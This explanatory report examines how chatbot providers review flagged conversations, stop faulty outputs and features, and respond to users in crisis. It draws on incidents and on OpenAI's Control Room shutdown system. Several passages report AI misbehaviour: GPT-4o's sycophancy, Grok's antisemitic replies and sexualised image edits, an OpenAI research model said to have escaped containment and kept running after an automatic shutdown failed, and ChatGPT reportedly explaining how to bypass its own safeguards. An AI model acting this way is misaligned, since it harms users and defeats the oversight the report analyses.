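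Researchers who employ people for similar work take precautions. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They screened the labellers, warned them about the content and let them withdraw at any time. Employees who depend on the wage can't withdraw as easily, but a provider can rotate them between severe and mild cases, blur images by default and limit their hours on the worst queues. The staffing calculation has to include these limits from the start. If reviewers read for four hours a shift instead of six, the team of 150 becomes 225.

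### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that human review becomes nominal once the work persistently exceeds the time available. People still sign off on outputs, but they no longer really examine them. The condition for real review is

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ is the time each needs and $C$ is the reviewers' total time. In the example, $V$ is 10,900, $L$ is three minutes and $C$ is 545 hours a day. If cases grow by 30% a year and the team stays the same size, the time for each case falls to 82 seconds after three years and 48 seconds after five. ChatGPT's daily messages grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. At that rate three minutes would become 31 seconds in a single year.

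When reviewers have less time for each case, they find a smaller share of the problems. This can be hard to notice because the number they catch can hold steady while the number they miss climbs. Research on patent examiners, which Naito cites, offers some evidence that haste has this effect. Examiners whose promotion reduced the hours they had for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

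Hiring helps less than one might expect if the work grows by a percentage each year and the team by a fixed number. With a constant team, the time until overload is

$$t^* = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

where $s$ is capacity divided by current work and $g$ is the yearly growth of the work. At 30% growth, a team twice as large as necessary lasts 2.6 years. A team that starts with 20% to spare, and each year adds a fifth of its original size, lasts about two. Slowing the growth buys much more time, so Naito proposes limiting how much work reaches reviewers.

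Naito writes about patents, court filings and peer review. Unlike a patent office, a chatbot company usually earns more revenue as use grows, so it can expand its review team by the same percentage. The 150 reviewers in the example would cost about $6 million a year at the $20 an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assume for moderators. Ten times the traffic would need 1,500 people and $62 million, which a company with that many users might well afford. Review capacity would then depend mostly on the company's willingness to pay, except during a surge, when no company can train people fast enough.

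The other reply is that automation can shrink the queue. If a better classifier cut the example's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.02% without missing more harmful conversations, the cases would fall from 10,900 to 2,900 a day and the team from 150 to 40. Naito would count this as a one-off saving. Growth of 30% a year would cancel it out in five years, and growth at ChatGPT's earlier rate would do so in nine months. However, classifiers can improve repeatedly, and steady improvement slows the growth of the workload. Even a perfect classifier would leave the 1,000 harmful conversations a day, which would take about 14 people to review.

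Meta is acting on this reply. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* describes deploying more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. The company is also using AI to help measure how much violating content remains. If both systems miss the same violations, the measurements will understate the problem. Naito objects to AI checking AI on similar grounds, because somebody still has to verify the checker. But that task need not grow with traffic, since a random sample of 10,000 decisions estimates an error rate about as well for 100 million conversations as for 10 million. Sampling can reveal an automated filter's common errors, but it does not help a particular user who is in immediate danger.

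Tonneau and colleagues tested both sides of the argument on tweets from one day in September 2022. No classifier could remove hate speech on its own without either deleting many harmless tweets or missing much of the hate. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, had the same problem. But the classifiers ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. The team then simulated moderators working down that ranking, which also accounted for how much attention each tweet was getting.

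With the number of moderators that X reported in late 2023, this would have prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. English, French and German tweets were moderated fairly well, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets were practically unmoderated. Preventing 80% of the engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of X's yearly revenue, and doing so in all eight languages studied would have cost about 7.9%. Review on X was therefore failing because the company employed too few moderators in the right languages, although it could have afforded more.

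A few popular tweets cause much of the exposure to hate, so moderators can reduce it a lot by removing those first. A chatbot provider can't expect the same return, because each private conversation has only one reader, and every harmful conversation that reviewers miss leaves another person without help.

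## Stopping an output, an account, a feature or a whole service

After a reviewer or classifier finds a problem, somebody has to stop it. The controls range from cutting off a single reply to shutting down the whole service. A narrow control doesn't affect other users but may miss much of the harm, while a wide one also stops a lot of harmless use.

### Seven controls, from narrowest to widest

The times in this table run from the decision to act. The upper figure for a rollback comes from OpenAI's experience in 2025. The other times are rough estimates for a well-built service.

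| Control | Who can usually order it | Time to take effect | Harmless use it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a reply | Software | A second or two | The rest of that answer |
| End a conversation | Software or a reviewer | Seconds | Anything else the user was doing in that chat |
| Suspend an account | A reviewer with permission, or software in clear cases | Seconds to minutes | Everything else that user does with the service |
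| Change the system instructions or a filter | An engineer, often with a colleague's approval | Minutes to hours | Similar requests from all users |
| Switch off a feature | The engineer on call or a shift leader | Minutes | All ordinary use of the feature |
| Roll back the model | A senior engineer or product manager | Hours to a day | Use that relies on the newer version's improvements |
| Shut down the service | Senior management | Minutes | Everything |

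A chatbot usually displays its answer as it writes, and an output classifier can check the text as it appears and stop it partway. A human reviewer could not step in, because a long answer may be complete in five or ten seconds. However, the user has already seen the beginning when the classifier stops the answer. If the chatbot tells the heart patient that another tablet is fine "unless you have already taken one today", and the classifier cuts the sentence off before "unless", the fragment is more dangerous than the full answer. The provider can replace the partial text with a warning, or hold back each paragraph until the classifier has checked it, which makes every reply slower.

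Ending a chat prevents further harm in it, but the user can open a new one and ask again. If the service uses earlier chats as context, the new one may continue from where the old one stopped. A user in distress may also feel abandoned when the chat ends, so having a person take over could be better for them.

Suspending an account is effective against someone who keeps misusing the service. It can fail if an open session continues until the login expires, or if the person registers again with another email address. It also locks the user out of their own documents and past chats. Some bans are mistaken, as Anthropic's appeals showed, so a short suspension while someone reviews the case is often safer than a permanent ban.

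System instructions are text that the provider places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Engineers can change them, or add a rule to a filter, without retraining the model. A rule that blocks questions about repeating a dose would protect the heart patient, but it would also turn away nurses and worried parents. The model may follow a new instruction only some of the time, and a hasty change can introduce a new fault.

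Engineers can switch off a feature only if they built a switch for it in advance. Even then, users may be able to reach the same function another way, such as through a separate app.

A rollback requires the provider to keep the earlier version ready to run on enough machines. It helps only if the update introduced the fault. If the wrong answer about heart medicine had been in the model for a year, the previous version would give it too. A rollback also brings back any faults that the update had fixed.

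Shutting down the service stops every conversation running on the provider's own machines. The most likely failure is that nobody orders the shutdown, because the people with the authority to do so know the losses it would cause.

### What "immediately" can mean

The delay between the first harmful output and the last has four parts:

- Detection lasts until a person or a piece of software recognises the problem.
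- Decision lasts until someone with authority gives the order.
- Execution is the time it takes to operate the control.
- Spread is the time until every server obeys. A large service runs on many machines in several regions, and some of them keep temporary copies of old settings.

A company that promises to act "immediately" may be counting only the last two. OpenAI's promise of immediate bans, for instance, covers only the time after it has reached a verdict.

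Detection and decision usually take longest. Execution and spread are mostly automated, and staff can practise them in drills, but evidence of a new fault arrives slowly. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and a new model version gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000. That makes about 42 dangerous answers an hour. If one affected user in 50 reports the problem, ten reports take about 12 hours to arrive, and someone still has to notice that they describe the same fault.

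The decision is slow because the person in charge has to weigh uncertain evidence of harm against the certain loss of part of the service. They may also want to find the cause first, or need to wake a manager.

Stopping by default can shorten this step. For its internal research, OpenAI has adopted a rule that stops a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The process therefore stops if staff are unsure or don't respond. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A public chatbot could use a similar rule for single features, but its alerts would have to be seldom wrong, or users would keep losing features overnight for no reason.

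### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- On Thursday 24 April the company began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday.
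- Staff spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday it was clear to them that the model was misbehaving.
- Late on Sunday night they changed the system instructions, to reduce much of the effect quickly.
- On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The first countermeasure therefore came roughly three days after the release began, and the old version was back everywhere after about five days. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

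The main gap was in detection. None of the tests that decided whether to release the model measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results looked good, but people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model could easily do well on this test. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, which OpenAI thinks probably made it more agreeable.

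Before the April release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had no authority to block it, reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

The controls worked, but the rollback was slow, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. That is a good reason to also have a quicker partial fix available. Restoring the earlier version did not eliminate ChatGPT's excessive agreement. Allan Brooks's conversations about his supposed mathematical discovery took place in May, after the rollback.

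### Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of what happened:

- At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use.
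- On the morning of 8 July, staff noticed the bad replies and began to investigate.
- The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot on X. That puts the stop at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, or early evening in New York.

xAI didn't give the hour at which staff noticed. If it was 8 a.m., detection took nine hours and another seven passed before the stop. The company said that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones made the difference. Engineers need to do this to repair the fault, but they could have paused the public replies first and experimented afterwards.

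xAI had a working control, and a fairly narrow one. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that users could still talk to Grok privately while its X account was frozen. The missing parts seem to have been detection overnight and then authority during the day. Perhaps nobody on duty was allowed to pause Grok without an explanation of the fault, or perhaps the people who could do so chose to wait. xAI's statement doesn't settle which.

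Its explanation of the cause may also be incomplete. The obsolete instructions told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to an earlier change, made by xAI over the 4 July weekend, that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Either way, the trouble came from text that engineers can edit in minutes. A provider should therefore monitor a change to the instructions as closely as a new model, and preferably not make one late at night unless someone will be reading the output overnight.

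### Grok's sexualised images in January 2026

Around the start of 2026, X users were getting Grok to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Researchers had found that it produced thousands of them an hour, according to Nolan (2026). X tightened its restrictions in steps:

- In about the first week of January, Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, as Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) recounts.
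- On 9 January Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. TechSpot (2026) pointed out that anybody could still make them in the separate Grok app.
- On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. DW quotes the statement, which applied the block to paying subscribers too and added restrictions by location.
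- On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) wrote that, according to multiple reports, the block was not yet working. A second article in TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that users could easily get around it.

X knew about the problem by the day Ofcom contacted it, but took around nine more days to announce a block on the harmful edits themselves. Even at 1,000 images an hour, Grok would have produced more than 200,000 in that time, though the rate probably changed after 9 January. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports that the company first responded to journalists with "legacy media lies", which does not suggest that it was looking for the fastest way to stop the edits.

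X evidently had some control over the feature, because it removed image editing for non-paying users on 9 January. It could presumably have done the same for everyone until a better filter was ready, so at first it lacked a decision by the people with authority. From 14 January it also lacked a working control, if the reports of failures and workarounds were right.

The restriction to subscribers was a poor control because it depended on whether people had paid rather than what they asked for. It stopped non-paying users from making harmless edits with Grok on X, such as brightening a holiday photograph, and still let subscribers ask it to undress a stranger. Subscribers are easier to identify, which may deter some of them, but identifying the maker of an image does little for its victim. Ofcom called the later block welcome and continued its investigation.

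### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Carrying out the stop can also take the longest. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about an internal research model within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Nearly 90% of the delay therefore came after the alert was acknowledged. It isn't clear why the manual stop took so long, but whoever acknowledges an alert should also have to check that the stop has worked.

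In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping such work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output halts within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene". OpenAI covered the same safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

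凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the halt works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped. A job must repeatedly send requests to OpenAI's servers to run the model, and at its next request the servers check whether it still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, they reject the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to spread because the servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay.

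If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests that depend on it. This design, which engineers call failing closed, prevents a broken control from leaving a model running unnoticed. When a research job is stopped this way, some work is lost. If a public chatbot used the same design, a fault in the control system would cut off every user at once, so the provider would need a backup control system.

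The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's internal research, not to ChatGPT. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all research on the company's most advanced models and is being extended to other research. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system that already has its own ways to take a model offline and handle emergencies, but it did not say how long these take.

The two accounts of the figure also measure the time from slightly different points. OpenAI counts from the decision, while 凤凰网 counts from the moment Control Room receives the order. The difference is negligible when software gives the order, but if a person decides to stop a job and then spends five minutes finding the right screen, only OpenAI's count includes those minutes.

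### Models that the provider cannot reach

All of these controls work best when the model runs on the provider's own servers and people use it through the provider's own app. Many people use a model through another business, such as a bank whose chatbot sends each customer's question to the provider. The bank writes the system instructions and decides which features to offer. The provider can refuse the bank's requests, but that cuts off all of the bank's customers because of a problem with one. If the bank attaches an identifier for each customer, as OpenAI asks developers to do, the provider can block a single customer.

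A rollback may not affect the bank either. Businesses often set their software to use one version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. If that version is faulty, the bank has to switch to another or the model company has to withdraw it. If a business runs the model on its own servers, the model company may have no control over it except through their contract. In China, both GB/T 45654-2025 and the Interim Measures cover models offered to the public through a programming interface.

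Models that run on a phone or laptop are harder still, because the device may be offline. Clause 6.7 of the standard, in the translation by CSET, deals with them in several ways:

- Users must activate the service through official channels before they first use it.
- The device must have a safety module that checks the output with keyword lists or similar technology and keeps safety logs.
- The provider must update the keyword lists and push new security policies when the device connects to the network.
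- It must fix security flaws promptly, for example by sending a patch, and repeatedly remind users who haven't installed a major update for a long time.

The clause doesn't require a way to switch the model off remotely, so a user who stays offline or ignores the reminders can keep using a faulty model for months. During that time the keyword lists are the main defence, and they would probably miss the heart-medicine error. A provider could make the model stop working after, say, 30 days without a connection. That would limit how long a faulty model stays in use, but it would also cut off people who chose the model because they have no reliable internet access.

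Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. The developer can remove the download page and publish a corrected version, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can also remove safety measures. Marketing AI Institute quotes Roetzer on the GPT-4o rollback: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." That is true of copies other people hold, but a company that offers a public chatbot built on published weights can still roll back its own service. Unlike a company that rents its model, it can also keep the old version for as long as it likes, whatever the developer does.

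### Weighing the cost of stopping

Take the service with 10 million conversations a day again, which handles about 417,000 an hour. Assume that 3% of them, or 12,500, concern medicines, and that a faulty update makes one in a hundred of those dangerous. That is 125 dangerous conversations an hour. The provider could respond in several ways:

| Response | Conversations stopped per hour | Dangerous ones stopped | Harmless ones stopped for each dangerous one |
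|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the service | 417,000 | 125 | about 3,300 |
| Switch off medical answers | 12,500 | 125 | 99 |
| Block questions about repeating a dose | 500 | 100 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the filter blocks 500 conversations an hour and catches 100 of the dangerous ones. The filter disrupts harmless users the least but lets 25 dangerous conversations an hour through. If those answers could kill someone, switching off medical answers is the better first step, and the provider can narrow the block once it understands the fault. Shutting down the whole service makes sense if nobody yet knows which conversations the fault affects, or if the narrower controls fail.

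These ratios give every harmless conversation the same weight, but blocking some does more harm than blocking others. Someone who wants a birthday poem can wait until tomorrow, while someone who has a question about their medication at three in the morning and nobody else to ask might guess, or turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. A provider that switches off medical answers should therefore tell users where else to get help, such as from a pharmacist or a medical helpline. Businesses that have built the model into their products also need a warning and a way to learn when the service is back.

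The harm a stop causes also depends on how long it lasts, so a short pause is easier to justify than an indefinite one. A provider could let the shift leader switch off any single feature for an hour without asking anyone, and require a director to approve an extension. A false alarm would then disable one feature for an hour. Under such a rule, someone at xAI could have paused Grok's public replies on the morning of 8 July and looked for the cause afterwards.

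## Responding when a user may harm themselves or someone else

Ending a conversation with a suicidal user doesn't make them safer, and it may cut them off from the only place where they have talked about suicide. A provider has five main ways to respond instead: reply supportively with a helpline number, switch to a different model, have a human take over, message a parent or emergency contact, or report the situation to the police. The later options can do more for someone in immediate danger, but they are more intrusive and do more harm when the alarm is false.

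### Five possible responses

ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the US, to Samaritans in the UK and to an online directory elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Software can do this within seconds, and an unnecessary helpline number does little harm. Doing it every time is harder, because in a long chat ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first but later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites that finding to argue for a legal duty of care.

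Switching models, as OpenAI's router does for sensitive parts of a conversation, is just as fast, but it helps only if the second model handles distress better. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so up to three-quarters of the poor responses could remain.

In a human takeover, a trained responder can ask follow-up questions and find out whether the user is alone. The responder must speak the user's language, know something about local services and have enough time to stay in the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering a network of licensed professionals that people could reach through ChatGPT. This would resemble a takeover, except that the user would choose to contact the professional.

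Alerting someone close to the user involves a person who can check on them in person. OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its software and reviewers detect possible acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations. Adult users can name one trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. Reviewers then decide whether to send a short notice, which gives the general reason but no chat details. Both features work only if someone set them up beforehand, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

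A report to the police may be the only way to protect a third person who doesn't know about the threat. It also leaves officers who know little about the conversation to decide how to respond. In the US, the Stored Communications Act allows companies to voluntarily disclose user data in an emergency. AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese technology article, points out that the law doesn't set safety standards for these companies, so each one largely decides for itself when to call the police.

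### How China dropped mandatory takeover

China came close to making human takeover compulsory for companion chatbots. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of its measures on human-like interactive services. The final version followed in April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* provides an English translation. The relevant provisions changed as follows:

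| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| User clearly states an intention of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 11) | The provider takes necessary intervention measures, such as giving assistance, and promptly contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13) |
| Contact details at registration | Required for minors and older people (Article 11) | Required from users in general, as necessary (Article 12) |
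| What the safety assessment covers | How the provider identifies high-risk users, its emergency measures and human takeover (Article 22) | How it identifies extreme situations, its emergency response and "intervention management" (Article 23) |
| Major safety risk involving a user | Restrict or end that user's service, keep records and report to the authorities (Article 23) | No equivalent, since Article 24 covers risks in the service itself |

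The final text still allows human takeover, but a provider could also comply with an automated offer of help and an automated message to the emergency contact. Under the draft, inspectors could have asked how often a person had taken over and how long it took. The term "intervention management" is so broad that they will now have to ask each provider what it counts as an intervention.

Article 13 also requires the same intervention and contact when a user faces or has suffered a major loss of property, for example through a scam. In such cases, the draft required only a comforting reply and details of professional help for most users. For older users, it also required a message to their emergency contact.

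While the draft rules were open for comment, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected to having a human take over the conversation. He argued that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. Singer and Sheehan also call the requirement "logistically complicated".

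Daum's objection is strongest when a person joins the conversation without warning. A service could ask "Would you like to talk to a person now?" and tell users at registration that it might do so. Some people in danger would say no, and the draft did not provide for that. The final measures keep the duty to contact a guardian, but a teenager may fear a parent more than a stranger. Unlike California's law on companion chatbots, Article 13 has no exception for a parent who might hurt the child.

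The authorities don't appear to have explained publicly why they dropped the takeover requirement. The newsletter Geopolitechs groups the change with other rigid requirements the authorities relaxed, and interprets it as part of a more pragmatic approach.

Companies can also avoid the duties by withdrawing a product. *热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔, 2026) reported that the chatbots Doubao and Qwen both ended their custom agents on 15 July 2026, the day the measures took effect. Doubao attributed this to a product adjustment. A professor 崔 interviewed linked the withdrawals to the agents' long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can create the continuing emotional interaction that the measures regulate. The duty to intervene in a crisis may also have played a part, but nothing in the companies' notices shows that it did.

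### How many people takeover would need

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February, and the number reached 1.2 billion in September. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.8 million people a week now show these signs, or about 257,000 a day.

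The table estimates how many staff are needed to take over once for each of them. As in the earlier staffing example, each employee spends 30 hours a week on cases, less 15% for absence and training.

| Time with each user | Takeover for all 1.8 million | Takeover for one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11,800 people | 1,200 people |
| 30 minutes | 35,300 people | 3,500 people |
| 60 minutes | 70,600 people | 7,100 people |

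The right-hand column may be closer to the Chinese draft, which required takeover only when a user clearly stated an intention. Thirty minutes for every user in the wider group would cost about $1.5 billion a year at $20 an hour, and trained counsellors earn more than $20 an hour in many countries. The bigger obstacle is probably finding 35,000 people who can do this work in dozens of languages.

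These figures are also based on the assumption that detection is perfect. If software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other users each week, it would add 1.2 million false alarms. Counsellors would then join the chats of people who were not at risk, such as a novelist working on a sad chapter.

Takeover is harder for a small service, relative to its size. Suppose a companion chatbot has 100,000 weekly users and the same 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning. That makes about 21 people a day, or 75 hours of conversation a week at 30 minutes each. One person on duty would be busy almost half the time, so another user in crisis would often have to wait. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take about 13 employees, or one for every 7,700 users, compared with one for every 34,000 at ChatGPT. Nomi's seven employees could not do it. The need may be higher still, because lonely people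 may be more likely to use companion services.

A small provider could pay an existing crisis line to take these conversations, or connect users to one directly. That seems a better use of money than hiring a handful of its own counsellors, if the crisis line agrees and has enough staff.

### What OpenAI reviews and whom it tells

Under the policy OpenAI published in August 2025, it may tell the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

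The policy has since changed in several ways:

- OpenAI considered an exception for young people. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that chief executive Sam Altman thought it might be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person seriously discusses suicide and the company can't reach the parents. At that point there was no final decision.
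- By April 2026, OpenAI had replaced "may refer" with a statement that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. Reviewers could find such a risk even if the user hadn't named a target, a method and a time, and mental health experts helped with difficult cases.
- In May 2026 it introduced the trusted contact for adults at risk of self-harm.
- On 30 October 2026 it reported more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), it also announced automated ways to intervene earlier when someone fixates on violence, including ending the chat.

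AppSo still described the same division in August 2026, with threats to others going to the police and self-harm staying out of police hands.

The 200 referrals amount to about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for them. It would help to know how many threats reviewers read, how long those cases waited, and how many referrals police found to be mistaken. OpenAI's first regular safety report is due in early 2027 and could include these figures.

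OpenAI's review team may also be struggling with its workload. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. OpenAI's one-hour target applies to trusted contact alerts, so it cannot be used to judge how long other cases wait.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had already flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in 2025. The main events were:

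- OpenAI's systems flagged the account. The company banned it but did not tell the police, because it judged that the case fell short of its standard for referral. oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* takes this account from CBS News.
- About a dozen employees had discussed the account, The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but managers decided against it.
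- OpenAI later wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, about new rules for referrals. Under these rules it would now report such a user, according to Machine Brief's *OpenAI Would Now Alert Police About the Canadian Shooter*.
- Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account.
- In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. The province also alleges that the company never delivered promised safety reforms, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports.
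- The same month, an American journalist revealed some of the attacker's conversations and reported that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards. The federal government said that this raised "serious questions", according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*.
- In October OpenAI challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, as The Canadian Press (2026) reports.

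Most of the company's intervention capability worked in this case. Software detected the danger, people read the conversations, and someone with authority used a control that worked. More reviewers or a better classifier would probably not have changed the outcome, because the company had noticed the account but chose the wrong response.

Requiring an "imminent" risk is part of the problem. That standard suits a user who says they will attack someone tonight, but months passed between the ban and the shooting. A company that waits for a date and a target will miss people who are still deciding. OpenAI's April policy no longer requires users to state either, but it still requires an imminent risk, and it's hard to see how reviewers would apply that to another user who was months away from an attack.

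The ban also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor that account, where later messages might have shown a firmer plan. Keeping a dangerous user on the service just to watch them would be hard to defend, since the chatbot might help them in the meantime. But a ban for violence is the last good moment to decide about a referral, so it makes sense for a second reviewer to check that decision before the account is closed.

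Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found grounds to act, or filed the report and done nothing. Reviewers would also have had to pick out this account from all the others containing violent writing. Suppose that a provider bans 5,000 people a year for equally alarming conversations and one of them will later attack somebody. Reporting them all would alert the police to that person and to 4,999 others. This could still be reasonable if officers first check police records, which the provider can't see, for weapons or earlier complaints, and visit only a few people. It would be a poor policy if every report sent armed officers to a house.

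### Lawsuits over flags that nobody acted on

The best-known self-harm case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

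If both claims are accurate, the service kept repeating its mildest response. A provider can avoid this with a rule that escalates a case after a set number of flags, for example by sending it to a reviewer after the third flag in a week.

The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation technology detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. This supports their argument that the company could have known about Adam, but it doesn't mean that every flag is reliable enough to act on. If the software were right about 99.8% of ChatGPT's weekly users, both those in danger and those who aren't, it would correctly flag 1.8 million and wrongly flag 2.4 million. But a mistake is far less likely with 377 flags on one account than with a single flag.

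State governments have made similar complaints. Several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Florida sued that month, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These claims mostly concern marketing and the chatbot's answers, so a ruling might not settle what a company must do once a reviewer has seen a threat. The suits by British Columbia and by families of the Tumbler Ridge victims address that question more directly.

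A ruling that a company must warn the police about threats it has flagged could expose companies to more liability the more closely they monitor their users, while a company that barely monitors could say it never knew of a threat. The duty of care that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for children would reduce this problem, because it would cover harms that a company could reasonably have foreseen as well as those it noticed.

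### Whether providers should report their users

A referral appears to have worked in a Florida case described by AppSo and by IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and after human review the company reported him to the FBI. In May 2026 federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, which arrested him about six days later. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking and a written threat to kill, and received eight years' probation.

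Nobody can prove that he would have carried out the threat, but detectives could compare what he told the chatbot with what he was doing. He had described waiting for her outside her gym with a gun, and she had saved threatening messages he sent her. This was a much easier case than Tumbler Ridge seems to have been, because he had named a victim, a place and a deadline. It's unclear how long OpenAI took to report him.

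Such evidence can also mislead. The police file contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning, and the woman's evidence supported that reading. In a case with no other evidence, the replies could show that the user was writing a crime story, or that the chatbot had encouraged the threats. A provider should send enough of the conversation for an officer to judge the messages in context.

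Most threats people type are not plans. They may be jokes, fiction, or anger that will soon pass. A mistaken report can bring armed police to a person who has done nothing, and someone who gets into another person's account could trigger a visit on purpose. Suicidal users may panic when officers arrive, which is a good reason for OpenAI to try a trusted contact first, though a contact who is asleep or abroad can't help much.

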